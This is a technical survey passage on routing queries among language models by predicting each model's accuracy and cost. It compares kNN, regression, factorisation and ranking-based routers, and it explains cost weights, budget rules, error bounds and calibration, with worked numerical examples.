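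The formula is almost the same as IRT-Router's, but u_m replaces θ_m and V e(x) replaces a_x. IRT-Router also subtracts the same b_x from every candidate's score before applying σ, but this doesn't change their order. The practical difference is that factorisation fits each candidate's vector directly to its marks, whereas IRT-Router calculates it from a description of the candidate.

The length of the vectors limits how many kinds of specialist a factorisation can represent. With length 1, it can represent only a single contrast between candidates. If the length is at least the number of candidates in the pool, the factorisation can produce any set of weights that separate linear regressions could, despite the shared V.

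### Simple predictors against complex ones

Yang Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, tested whether more elaborate predictors are worth using. The text experiments covered ten pools of models. Nine pools each contained models from one family, such as Claude or Qwen2.5, with results from a public leaderboard, and the tenth was RouterBench's pool of 11 models. Every predictor received the same BERT embeddings and estimated each candidate's score and cost. Li used 70% of the queries for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and measured each predictor by the area under the curve of performance against cost as λ varies, on a scale up to 100.

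| Predictor | Average area |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.35 |
| kNN, 10 neighbours | 49.23 |
| kNN, 100 neighbours | 52.68 |
| One linear regression per candidate | 53.14 |
| Matrix factorisation, linear | 52.73 |
| One neural network per candidate | 51.71 |
| Matrix factorisation with a neural network | 52.88 |
| Graph network, 100 neighbours | 51.82 |
| Attention network, 100 neighbours | 50.18 |
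| Oracle router | 64.91 |

kNN with 100 neighbours beat the graph and attention networks, which read the same kind of neighbour records through many more fitted weights. Linear regression did slightly better than kNN on average and on eight of the ten pools. The best text-only choice in Li's data was therefore the linear model, although the paper's title and conclusions emphasise kNN. On ten further pools with questions about images, kNN led with 72.12, compared with 71.75 for the graph network and 71.68 for linear regression.

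The linear factorisation used vectors of 128 numbers for pools of at most 11 models, so it could represent the same weights as the separate regressions. This helps explain why they scored similarly. But sharing did help the neural networks, as one factorised network shared by all candidates scored 1.17 points more than a separate network for each.

kNN's result depended heavily on k. On the Qwen2.5 pool, it scored 56.18 with 100 neighbours but 39.67 with 10, which is below the 41.98 for random choice. The comparison also leaves out the best single model, so it doesn't show how much any of these predictors gained from reading the query.

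kNN took 66 seconds to route all of RouterBench's queries on a CPU and linear regression took 85, while the graph and attention networks took 866 to 906 seconds on a GPU. The timings aren't reliable enough to rank the simple methods by speed, since kNN took longer with 10 neighbours than with 100.

### How many training queries each needs

Li explains kNN's success by what the paper calls locality. Suppose that whenever two queries lie within a distance δ of each other, each candidate's value on them differs by less than ε, and that ε shrinks as δ does. To choose a candidate within about ε of the best, kNN needs a number of training queries proportional to

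1/δ^d

Here d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the embeddings really vary. A neural network with L layers needs at least a number proportional to

L/ε²

The estimated d for RouterBench's embeddings was between 2 and 28, although each embedding has 768 numbers. Li concludes that kNN needs fewer training queries than a network does.

The conclusion depends on how quickly ε shrinks, so it doesn't follow from the formulas alone. If differences in value are proportional to distance, so that ε = δ, kNN needs about 1/ε^d queries. With ε = 0.1, that is 100 queries for d = 2 but ten billion for d = 10, while the minimum for a three-layer network is 300. These figures ignore constant factors, which the theory does not specify. Still, kNN has a clear advantage only if d is very small or if performance barely changes between neighbouring queries.

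Li has direct evidence of locality. On two datasets, the candidates' scores agreed less for pairs of queries that were further apart, with correlations between distance and agreement of −0.815 and −0.875. Li grouped the pairs by distance, which averages out the variation between individual pairs, so distance predicts agreement less well for a single pair than for the groups. The paper recommends measuring this correlation before choosing kNN, and being cautious with a query whose k-th neighbour is unusually far away or whose neighbours disagree.

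### When a model joins the pool

The predictor families need very different amounts of new data when a provider releases a model.

kNN, separate regressions and tree ensembles learn about a candidate only from its own marks. The usual procedure is to run the new model on the whole training set and then add a column or fit one more regression. A smaller sample is possible but makes the predictions worse. If the new model has answered one training query in ten, only about 10 of a query's 100 nearest neighbours have a mark for it.

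With a shared network or a factorisation, the builder can freeze the shared weights learned from older candidates and fit only the new candidate's own parameters. With Li's settings, the linear factorisation has 128 parameters to fit, compared with 769 for a separate regression on the same embedding. The Rasch model has only one, θ. If the new model has answered 50 queries of known difficulty and was right about half the time, the standard error of θ is about 0.28, equivalent to 7 percentage points of accuracy on those queries. But θ does not show what the model specialises in.

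IRT-Router needs no marks for a new candidate, because it computes the candidate's abilities from its description. Song and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not among the 20 training models. The two versions of IRT-Router predicted whether its answers would be right with an accuracy of 67% and 68%, compared with 34% for the predictor from RouterBench. RouterBench's predictor ranked the queries no better than chance, so its 34% accuracy implies that about two thirds or more of the cases had the same outcome. Always predicting that outcome would therefore score about as well as IRT-Router did. The two versions ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.62. The training models provided only 20 descriptions for fitting the 25 × 768 = 19,200 weights in W_θ.

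*Breaking Model Lock-in* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates a query's difficulty from each model's profile. Its router, ZeroRouter, keeps its representation of difficulty when a new model is added, so it doesn't need full retraining.

### UniRoute

A middle course is to run the new model on a small, well-chosen set of queries and describe it by its mistakes. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, call their version UniRoute. Its simpler form works as follows:

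1. The builder embeds a large set of training queries and groups them into K clusters. This step needs no answers from any model.
2. The builder assembles a smaller set of representative queries with known answers and assigns each to its nearest cluster.
3. Every candidate answers the representative queries. Its share of wrong answers in each cluster gives a vector of K error rates, Ψ(m).
4. For a new query, the router finds the nearest cluster. The vector Φ(x) has a 1 for that cluster and 0 elsewhere, so the predicted error is Φ(x) · Ψ(m).
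5. The router picks the candidate with the lowest predicted error plus λ times its cost.

When a model joins the pool, the builder repeats only step 3, for that model. Suppose there are three clusters with 100 representative queries each, and a new model makes these errors:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Existing model | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

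If only accuracy matters, the router now sends mathematics and general-knowledge queries to the new model and programming queries to the existing one.

In UniRoute's second form, a query can belong partly to several clusters. A softmax over the query's embedding gives the weights in Φ(x), and the builder fits it to the marks of the models available at the time. For a query that is 70% mathematics and 30% programming, the predicted error is 0.19 for the new model and 0.185 for the existing one, so the query goes to the existing model. The simpler form would have sent it to the new one. Step 3 stays the same, and the builder does not refit the softmax when adding a model.

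UniRoute is a matrix factorisation in which the builder measures each candidate's vector instead of fitting it. It can represent specialisation between clusters but not within one, so it treats easy and hard programming queries alike if they fall in the same cluster. The dyadic models in classical algorithm selection also describe both the candidate and the instance, but they describe the candidate by the program's parameter settings, which aren't available for a closed language model.

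Jitkrittum and colleagues found the method effective on several public benchmarks, with pools that included more than 30 models absent from training. They described each new model using 10% of a benchmark's examples. For a dataset the size of SPROUT, describing a new model this way would take about 4,400 calls instead of 44,241.

The number of labels needed for each new model grows with the number of clusters. A measured error rate of 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.15 if the cluster has 10 representative queries and 0.05 if it has 100. With 20 clusters of 100 queries each, adding a model takes 2,000 calls. Using fewer clusters reduces the number of calls, but with a single cluster UniRoute has only each candidate's average error.

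### Routing with only a few labels

*Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (Lai and Ye, 2026) measured how these methods perform with much less data. On MMR-Bench, a benchmark of questions that combine text and images, each method was given between 8 and 64 marked queries per candidate, or 40% of each dataset. The table shows the average quality of the chosen models' answers, out of 100. The first row shows a method that ignores the query and uses only each candidate's average over the same marks.

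| Predictor | 8 queries | 16 queries | 64 queries | 40% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each candidate's marks | 70.67 | 73.11 | 74.40 | 75.76 |
| Weighted kNN | 69.75 | 71.23 | 71.93 | 72.82 |
| Ridge regression | 70.58 | 72.93 | 74.08 | 75.17 |
| Neural network | 70.26 | 72.83 | 74.00 | 75.23 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.00 | 73.38 | 73.80 | 76.04 |
| UniRoute | 69.90 | 72.63 | 74.31 | 76.07 |
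| RouteFM | 73.23 | 74.57 | 75.04 | 76.14 |

UniRoute did worse than the plain averages until it had 40% of the data, and then led them by only 0.31 points. Weighted kNN, which gives closer neighbours more influence, did worse than the averages throughout. This conflicts with Li's claim that kNN needs little data, though Li's results show how much a poor choice of k can hurt performance. Two other published routers scored exactly the same as the averages in every setting, so their choices evidently did not depend on the query in this test.

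RouteFM, Lai and Ye's own method, takes as input the new query and, for every candidate, a list of earlier queries with the candidate's score and relative cost on each. An attention network condenses each list into 24 vectors, compares the new query with both the vectors and the full list, and then compares the candidates with one another. It then predicts each candidate's quality and cost.

The network learned this procedure from 1.73 million results in four older datasets. Each training example contained 6 to 24 unnamed candidates in random order, so the network couldn't memorise particular models. Training minimised several losses at once, covering the error of each prediction, the order of the candidates, and the quality lost through a wrong choice. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and a builder adds a model by supplying a list of its results.

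With 8 labeled queries, RouteFM beat the best other method by 2.23 points. With 40% of the data, its lead shrank to 0.07 points, so its earlier training helps mainly when labels are scarce. Lai and Ye also tested adding a new model to an existing pool. With 8 results from the new model, RouteFM beat the refitted alternatives, but it needed 16 before routing over the larger pool beat routing over the old one.

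### When a provider changes a model

A correctness predictor learns the accuracy of the model version that produced its training labels. If the provider updates the model under the same name, the predictions stay the same even as the model's accuracy changes, because the predictor's only input is the query. If the model got worse, the router keeps sending it queries it now fails. An improvement is harder to notice in the router's records, because the router rarely picks a model predicted to fail and so collects few results that would contradict the prediction.

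Some providers sell dated versions of a model. Li's pools, for example, include three releases of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as separate candidates. A builder who requests a dated version avoids silent changes until the provider withdraws it. The replacement is then a new candidate that needs its own labels.

For models without dated versions, the builder can rerun a fixed set of queries at intervals and compare the marks with the stored ones. If 5% of marks change between identical runs, about as many as in Lee's test, and the changes go equally in both directions, the difference in accuracy between two runs of 200 queries has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a fall of 5 points would stand out but a fall of 2 would not. An update can also make a model better at programming and worse at translation without changing its average accuracy, so the set needs enough queries of each kind.

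When a candidate model changes, the work needed to repair the predictor depends on what the candidates share. With kNN or separate regressions, the builder has to replace all of the changed model's marks, because keeping the old ones would mix two versions of the model. With a shared network or a factorisation, the builder can keep the shared weights and refit only the parameters specific to the changed model. UniRoute needs the least extra work if its representative queries are also used for the regular check, because the same answers give the updated error rates.

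## From predicted accuracy to a choice

A correctness predictor returns one probability for each candidate, and the router still has to pick a single model. The usual choice rule is

r(x) = the m that maximises p̂_m(x) − λ ĉ_m(x)

where ĉ_m(x) is the predicted cost of running candidate m on query x. The expression being maximised is the candidate's predicted value.

### What the cost weight means

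The cost weight λ sets an exchange rate between accuracy and money. With costs in US cents, λ = 0.1 means that the user will give up ten percentage points of accuracy to save one cent. Dividing the rule's score by λ gives p̂/λ − ĉ and doesn't change which candidate scores highest. So 1/λ is the value of a correct answer, here ten cents, and a company that knows this value can set λ directly.

Most users have a budget instead. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* contains a proof that the same rule gives the highest accuracy for a given average cost per query. The core of the argument is short. Suppose that, with the true probabilities and costs, some λ makes the rule spend exactly the budget B on average. On every query, no other router's choice has a higher value of p − λc. Averaged over all queries, any other router r therefore satisfies

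accuracy of r − λ × cost of r ≤ accuracy of the rule − λB

If r also stays within the budget, its accuracy can't exceed the rule's. When many queries switch models at the same λ, there may be no λ at which the router spends exactly B. It then has to split the tied queries at random.

A builder tries several values of λ on validation queries and keeps the one whose average cost meets the budget. If the budget is unlimited, λ is 0. Values of λ from different papers aren't comparable because the formulas differ. In their comparison of 21 routers, Lu and colleagues use (1 − λ)p̂ − λc̃, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and c̃ is the model's cost divided by the most expensive candidate's cost on the same query. Their λ = 0.5 is equivalent to a weight of 1 on c̃ in the rule above.

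With only two models, the rule reduces to a threshold. Elbakoury and colleagues derive it as a condition on the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost. The router picks the expensive model A over the cheap model C when

(p̂_A − p̂_C) / (ĉ_A − ĉ_C) > λ

They warn against using this threshold in a cascade, because a cascade has already paid for the cheap model when it decides whether to continue. If C costs 0.2 cents and A costs 1 cent, choosing A instead of C adds 0.8 cents in a router, while moving on to A adds the full 1 cent in a cascade.

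### Budgets for each query

Some routers apply a budget to each query instead of to the average across queries, which can change the model they choose. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates each model's strength from pairwise votes, where a larger difference in strength means a higher chance of winning the vote. Its optimal router maximises the win rate on each prompt subject to a cap on expected cost, and may pick between models at random to meet the cap. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It excludes every model whose predicted cost is above the cap and picks the one with the highest score among the rest.

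Suppose that half of all queries are easy and half are hard. The cheap model costs 0.2 cents per query and the expensive one costs 1 cent. Both are right on 95% of the easy queries, but on the hard ones the cheap model is right 50% of the time and the expensive one 90%. The table shows the accuracy of each rule with a budget of 0.6 cents per query.

| Budget rule | Choice on hard queries | Accuracy |
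|---|---|---|
| 0.6 cents on average, using λ | always the expensive model | 92.5% |
| 0.6 cents expected on each query | each model half the time | 82.5% |
| At most 0.6 cents on each query | always the cheap model | 72.5% |

The first rule does best because it saves money on easy queries and spends it on hard ones. A spending cap on each query makes sense when no single request may cost too much, but it uses the same total budget less efficiently.

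### Why expected values are enough

A router can't know whether a candidate will answer correctly, only how likely that is given the query. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this is all it needs. A router's average value is an average over queries, and the term for each query depends only on the model chosen for that query. The router therefore maximises the average by picking, on each query separately, the candidate with the highest expected value:

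p_m(x) − λ c_m(x), where p_m(x) = E[y(x,m) | x] and c_m(x) = E[cost of m | x]

A router that follows this rule with the true expectations is the optimal router, because no router that uses only the query can do better on average. It is weaker than the oracle router, which chooses using the models' actual marks on each query. If two equally expensive models are each right half the time on some kind of query, and their mistakes are independent, the oracle router gets 75% of those queries right and the optimal router gets 50%.

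The result also explains why squared error and cross-entropy are suitable losses for training a predictor. Both are lowest, on average, when the prediction equals the conditional probability. A classifier that outputs only "right" or "wrong" discards the probabilities that the rule uses. It would label candidates with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 both as "right", and the router would then pick the cheaper one even if the 30-point gain in accuracy were worth the extra cost.

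Somerstep and colleagues' router, CARROT, puts estimates in place of the true expectations:

1. It splits the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. It fits predictors of accuracy and cost for every candidate on the training part.
3. For each weighting of accuracy against cost, it combines the two predictions and picks the candidate with the best result.
4. It measures the accuracy and cost of each resulting router on the test part.

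The fitting happens only once, and the same steps work for other quantities, such as delay, provided that the builder can predict them.

### Why the router has to predict cost

The cost term in the optimal rule is also an expected value, because the price per token is known in advance but the number of tokens in the answer isn't. At $10 per million output tokens, a 200-token answer costs 0.2 cents and a 5,000-token answer costs 5 cents. With λ = 0.1 for each cent spent, these costs reduce the model's value by 0.02 and 0.5, a much larger difference than most differences in accuracy between good models.

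Somerstep and colleagues criticise Šakota and colleagues' earlier router for assuming that published prices determine the cost, an assumption that fails when answers are open-ended. On SPROUT, CARROT predicts the numbers of input and output tokens and multiplies them by the prices. Most tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so the cost depends only on the length of the input and needs no prediction.

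Cost prediction matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Lai and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each candidate model's cost from the query embedding. Replacing its predictions with the true costs changed the routers' performance only slightly.

### How much a prediction error costs

Let v_m be the true value of candidate m on a query, and v̂_m its predicted value. Let b be the candidate with the highest true value and a the one the router picks. The loss from picking a can be written as

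v_b − v_a = (v_b − v̂_b) + (v̂_b − v̂_a) + (v̂_a − v_a)

The middle term is zero or negative, because the router picked the candidate with the highest predicted value. Therefore

v_b − v_a ≤ |v̂_b − v_b| + |v̂_a − v_a|

The value lost is at most the sum of the prediction errors for the truly best candidate and the chosen one. Each error is at most |p̂ − p| + λ|ĉ − c|, so an error in the predicted cost is weighted by λ.

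The margin is the difference in value between the best candidate and the second best. A wrong choice loses at least the margin, so the router can choose wrongly only if its errors in predicting the values of the best candidate and the chosen one add up to at least the margin. At least one of those errors must then be half the margin or more, a fact that Somerstep and colleagues use in their proofs.

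Suppose three models have true accuracies of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.60 and costs of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.02 cents, with λ = 0.1. The predictor predicts the first and third accuracies correctly but predicts 0.82 for the second.

| Model | True accuracy | Cost (cents) | True value | Predicted accuracy | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.820 | 0.92 | 0.820 |
| Second | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.860 | 0.82 | 0.800 |
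| Third | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.598 | 0.60 | 0.598 |

The second model is truly the best, by a margin of 0.04, but the router picks the first. It loses 0.04 in value, which is within the bound of 0.06 + 0 = 0.06. If the predictor had given the second model 0.85, the error of 0.03 would have been smaller than the margin, and the router would have picked the second model despite the error.

Choosing the first model is the wrong choice here, even though it raises accuracy. Over 10,000 such queries, it gives 400 more right answers than the second model but costs $80 more. If each right answer is worth ten cents, the extra answers are worth $40, so the user loses $40.

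Many prediction errors don't change which model is chosen. The predictor could put the third model's accuracy anywhere up to 0.86, which is 26 points too high, without changing an otherwise correct choice. An error that is the same for every candidate, such as judging a query too easy for all of them, also leaves the choice unchanged. The choice can be wrong only if the predictor underestimates the best candidate relative to another one.

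The margin also depends on λ, as the table shows for the same three models.

| λ (per cent spent) | Best model | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | 0.040 |
| 0.06 | second | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | second | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | second | 0.190 |
| 1.5 | second | 0.010 |
| 2 | third | 0.080 |

The best model changes at λ = 0.05 and again at about λ = 1.56, and near those points even a small prediction error can change the choice. The wrong choice loses little there because the top two models score almost the same. At λ = 0.06, for example, picking the second-best model loses only 0.008. The largest losses come from large errors on queries where the best model leads by a wide margin.

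### How fast the loss shrinks with more data

Somerstep and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem about how much training data a router needs. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each candidate's expected accuracy and cost change smoothly as the query's embedding changes. A number γ describes how smoothly, and larger values mean smoother.
- The embeddings fill a bounded region of a d-dimensional space fairly evenly, so no part of it has hardly any training queries.
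- Queries with small margins are rare. For every t > 0, the probability that the margin lies between 0 and t is at most K × t^α, where K is a constant.

The last assumption is the margin condition, which limits the share of queries with margins of t or less. With α = 1, halving t halves that limit, and a larger α makes near-ties rarer still. Exact ties don't count, because the choice between tied candidates doesn't matter.

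If only accuracy needs predicting, the expected loss compared with the optimal router shrinks in proportion to

n^(−γ(1+α) / (2γ+d))

where n is the number of training queries. The factor 1 + α comes from the margin. If the typical prediction error is ε, the router chooses wrongly mainly on queries with a margin of about ε or less. These make up at most about ε^α of all queries, and each wrong choice loses about ε, which gives a total of about ε^(1+α).

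With a suitable predictor, CARROT reaches this rate and is minimax optimal, meaning that no method can beat the rate by more than a constant factor on every problem that meets the assumptions. To prove that limit, Somerstep and colleagues construct problems in which the slightly better model varies across many small regions, and show that n queries aren't enough to identify it in all of them. So predicting each candidate's accuracy separately and then choosing gives a rate no worse than learning the choice directly.

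The rate can be very slow. With γ = 1 and α = 1, halving the loss takes 4 times as many queries if d = 2, but 64 times as many if d = 10. Li's estimates of the intrinsic dimension of RouterBench's embeddings ranged from 2 to 28, and at d = 28 the factor would be about 33,000. Without the margin condition (α = 0), the factor for d = 10 rises from 64 to 4,096.

The theorem gives limited guidance about actual routers. Its second assumption requires embeddings to fill a region of the full space, which they don't do if they vary in only a few directions. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a method called local polynomial regression predicts accurately enough to reach the rate, but their experiments used nearest neighbours and a fine-tuned text encoder. The result also leaves out the constants, which could determine which method works better with 30,000 training queries.

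### CARROT in tests

Somerstep and colleagues tested two versions of CARROT. One uses nearest neighbours, with 40 neighbours on RouterBench. The other fine-tunes RoBERTa, a text encoder, with all candidate models sharing every layer except the last. The researchers trained each version on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%.

On RouterBench, CARROT reached accuracy similar to GPT-4's at half the cost, and 95% of GPT-4's accuracy at a fifth of the cost. It didn't significantly exceed GPT-4's accuracy. On SPROUT, it matched or exceeded GPT-4o on each of the main benchmarks at 30% of the cost. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it was well ahead of the best single model, Qwen2-72B. As the weight on cost fell, CARROT gradually switched from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

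CARROT also did significantly better than RouteLLM's and Not Diamond's routers on RouterBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. Those routers chose between only two models, such as GPT-4 and Mixtral on RouterBench, while CARROT chose among all the available models. Somerstep and colleagues attribute the advantage to this larger choice, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting accuracy works better than predicting which model wins.

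In a fairer test of the plug-in approach, CARROT matched a router that chose from the same pool of models and was trained directly on one particular combination of accuracy and cost.

### Drift towards the most expensive model

Lai and colleagues found that as the budget grows, existing routers choose the strongest and most expensive model more often, even when a cheaper one would have done as well. They tested routers on four benchmarks: RouterBench, MMR-Bench, MixInstruct (which grades answers on a continuous scale) and RouterEval (which has a larger pool of models). They ran each router with 100 different caps on cost per query.

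A router could have overpaid on 93% to 97% of the queries in RouterBench, MMR-Bench and RouterEval, because at least two acceptable candidates had different costs. On MixInstruct, the share was 0.5% if only identical grades counted as equally good, 14% if grades could differ by 0.005 and 44% if they could differ by 0.02.

To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each candidate's score into two parts:

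S_m(q) = S̄_m + r_m(q)

S̄_m is the candidate's average score over all queries, and r_m(q) is the part specific to query q. The table shows how often the scores from four types of router favoured the premium model, first with the full score and then with only one of its parts. A value of 50% means no preference.

| Type of router | Full score | Average part only | Query-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
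| Regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

In every router except the classification router, the preference came almost entirely from the average part. Lai and colleagues explain that when a regression has weak evidence about a query, it predicts scores close to each model's average, so the premium model scores highest even where a cheaper one performs equally well. Rescaling the scores to equal variance hardly changed the preference.

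A second experiment used artificial scores in place of a trained router. With random errors that favoured no model, the premium model was chosen in 50% to 51% of cases on the four benchmarks. Adding a small bonus for the stronger models raised this share to 68% to 79%. When the team instead assigned the same bonuses to models at random, 200 times, the share returned to between 49% and 50%. A small constant bonus for the stronger models is therefore enough to produce the drift.

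The drift also appeared when the team tested three routers on their own training queries, so it isn't just a failure to generalise. JEV, the model that answers SeLMRoute's questions, showed it too. Lai and colleagues gave JEV 32 similar queries, with each candidate's results on them, and asked which candidate had the highest expected quality. With no cap on cost, JEV picked a more expensive model than necessary on 79% of all RouterBench queries.

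Part of this overpayment is visible only in hindsight. Suppose the three models in the worked example make independent mistakes. The first model and at least one cheaper model are then both right on 88% of queries. A router that has the true probabilities and no cost weight always picks the first model because of its average advantage of four points. Lai and colleagues' measure counts at least those 88% of queries as overpayment, even though no router that reads only the query could be more accurate.

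The measure therefore partly reflects the budget rule. Under a cap, cost doesn't affect the choice among models below the cap, so the router picks a model that is one point better even if it costs much more. With λ above 0, it picks that model only if the extra point is worth the extra cost.

However, including a cost penalty in the training target did not work well for Lai and colleagues. Their cost-penalised regression predicts quality minus λ times cost, and then applies the cap. It keeps λ fixed and varies the cap, whereas the usual rule varies λ with the budget. When trained on 60% of RouterBench's data, it matched the accuracy of the best single model only at nearly the same cost.

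### Training a router to rank

Lai and colleagues' own router, EquiRouter, learns from pairs of candidates. For each training query, it builds a list of pairs (i, j) in which i should rank above j. Candidate i ranks higher if its answer was better, or if the two answers were equally good and i was cheaper. If s_i and s_j are the scores, each pair adds

log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

to the loss, which is small when s_i is well above s_j. A weight ρ sets how much the pairs ordered by cost count compared with those ordered by quality.

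The network turns the query embedding into a vector shared by all candidates. For each candidate, it rescales and shifts this vector using numbers learned for that candidate, then combines the result with the candidate's own vector to compute the score. This lets the same feature of a query raise one model's score and lower another's.

EquiRouter still predicts quality. Its full loss adds a squared-error term to the ranking term. The squared-error and ranking weights are 10 and 1 on RouterBench, 33 and 0.15 on MMR-Bench, and 1 and 50 on MixInstruct. These weights don't directly measure each term's influence, because the two losses have different scales.

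The weight ρ works like a cost weight that ignores the size of the price difference. Consider the first two models in the worked example, assume independent mistakes, and take queries that the router can't tell apart. Only the first model is right on 11.0% of them, only the second on 7.0%, and they tie on the other 81.9%. Under the ranking loss alone, the cheaper second model gets the higher score if

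0.070 + 0.819ρ > 0.110

that is, if ρ is above about 0.05. With ρ = 0.1, as on RouterBench, the ranking term favours the second model. With ρ = 0.001, as on RouterEval, it favours the first. The result would be the same if the second model cost 0.99 cents instead of 0.2, although giving up four points of accuracy to save a hundredth of a cent is a poor trade at λ = 0.1. Changing ρ also means retraining, whereas λ can change at any time.

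### Prediction against ranking

The clearest evidence for the ranking loss is an experiment in the first version of Lai and colleagues' paper, from February 2026. They measured how much a router has to spend to match the accuracy of the best single model, as a percentage of that model's cost. EquiRouter needed 77% on RouterBench and 88% on MMR-Bench. The same network trained with squared error instead needed 96% and 98%. Its highest accuracy was practically the same with either loss, so the ranking loss mainly saved money.

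The November version of the paper reports a smaller saving on RouterBench. Over five runs with different data splits, EquiRouter needed 89.6% of the best single model's cost, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The table compares EquiRouter with the best other router when more of the data went to training. The table leaves out LLM-Blender, which reads the candidates' answers.

| Benchmark | Share of data for training | EquiRouter | Best other router |
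|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 60% | 91.9% | 88.7% (IRT-Router) |
| RouterBench | 80% | 87.9% | 88.1% (AvengersPro) |
| MMR-Bench | 60% | 87.3% | 88.8% (nearest neighbours) |
| MMR-Bench | 80% | 80.2% | 86.8% (nearest neighbours) |
| MixInstruct | 60% | 95.8% | 97.5% (EmbedLLM) |
| MixInstruct | 80% | 93.6% | 97.4% (EmbedLLM) |
| RouterEval | 60% | 79.9% | 77.7% (AvengersPro) |
| RouterEval | 80% | 79.0% | 78.3% (AvengersPro) |

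EquiRouter was cheapest in five of the eight cases. AvengersPro, which beat it on RouterEval, groups similar queries into clusters. The measure is sensitive to small differences in accuracy, because a router that falls just short of the best single model at every budget gets no score. The nearest-neighbours router got no score on RouterBench with 80% of the data, although its accuracy averaged over the whole range of costs was slightly higher than EquiRouter's (76.79% against 76.71%).

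Lu and colleagues compared the February version of EquiRouter with other routers in the same set-up. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks when cost doesn't matter, and two value scores, each calculated as (1 − λ) × quality − λ × relative cost and multiplied by 100. The first value score is an average over four settings of λ on the team's own benchmark of nine models. The second is for RouterBench at λ = 0.7, where cost counts heavily.

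| Router | Training goal | Accuracy | Value, nine models | Value, RouterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | prediction | 76.95% | 26.34 | 17.16 |
| Clusters, as in UniRoute | prediction | 76.78% | 26.39 | 17.08 |
| CARROT | prediction | 76.68% | 26.13 | 14.14 |
| EquiRouter | ranking | 76.79% | 26.36 | 14.58 |
| Prompt-to-Leaderboard | ranking | 76.50% | 26.16 | 14.53 |

EquiRouter has about the same accuracy as the simple predictors, and about the same value on the nine models. On RouterBench at λ = 0.7, the two simplest methods clearly outperform it. Lu and colleagues selected each router's settings for accuracy alone, which may have hurt some routers more than others when cost also counted.

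These comparisons give no general reason to prefer ranking, although in theory it uses the network's capacity on the differences that decide the choice. The usual rule subtracts a cost from a probability, so a builder must convert a score trained only for order into a probability before λ has a meaning. Predicted probabilities also need to be calibrated.

A builder can also favour cheaper models without a ranking loss by choosing the cheapest candidate whose predicted accuracy is within δ of the highest. By the same argument as for the loss bound, the accuracy lost is at most δ plus the prediction errors on the best candidate and the chosen one. Lee's table of models by task type broke near-ties similarly.

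EquiRouter applies such a tolerance during training on MixInstruct, where answers rarely get identical grades. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 increased the saving over the best single model from 2.7% to 5.3%, while the highest average quality fell only from 0.7499 to 0.7490. A tolerance of 0.05 reduced the highest quality to 0.714, and the router no longer matched the best single model at any budget. Lai and colleagues didn't include a router in their comparison that applies the tolerance to predicted accuracies after training, when a builder could adjust it without refitting anything.

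## Calibration of the predictions

The usual choice rule subtracts a charge for cost from each predicted accuracy. This makes sense only if the prediction behaves like a probability. If a correctness predictor gives a candidate 0.7 on a thousand queries, the candidate should answer about 700 of them correctly. A predictor is calibrated when this holds at every value q:

P(y(x,m) = 1 | p̂_m(x) = q) = q

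*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains calibration with weather forecasts. It should rain on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain.

### Measuring calibration

Few queries get exactly the same prediction, so researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width. They then compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of its queries that the model answered correctly. Suppose a candidate model answered 200 queries, and the predictions fall into three bins.

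| Average prediction | Queries | Right answers | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots observed accuracy against average predicted accuracy. If the predictions are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the first point lies above it because the candidate did better than predicted, and the third lies below it.

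The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of queries in each bin:

ECE = 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With a single bin, the average prediction would be 0.675 and the observed accuracy 0.625. The ECE would fall to 0.05 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The Brier score is the average of (p̂ − y)², the squared difference between prediction and mark. Lower is better, and it can be computed without bins. If every query in a bin has the bin's average prediction, the score in this example is 0.228.

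### Calibration without discrimination

A predictor that gave this candidate 0.625 on every query would have an ECE of zero, since the candidate is right on 125 of the 200. Its Brier score would be 0.234, slightly worse than the miscalibrated predictor's, because it doesn't separate easy queries from hard ones. AUC measures this ability, called discrimination.

If a router always predicts that a model's accuracy on a query equals its average accuracy, its predictions are calibrated, but when only accuracy matters it sends every query to the best single model. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) makes the same point with two calibrated predictors, only one of which is informative.

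Predictions with a high AUC can still be poorly calibrated. For example, squaring calibrated predictions ruins their calibration but leaves AUC unchanged, because the queries stay in the same order. AUC measures how well the predictions for one candidate rank different queries, but a router has to rank different candidates on the same query. A high AUC for every candidate therefore doesn't guarantee that their predictions are comparable.

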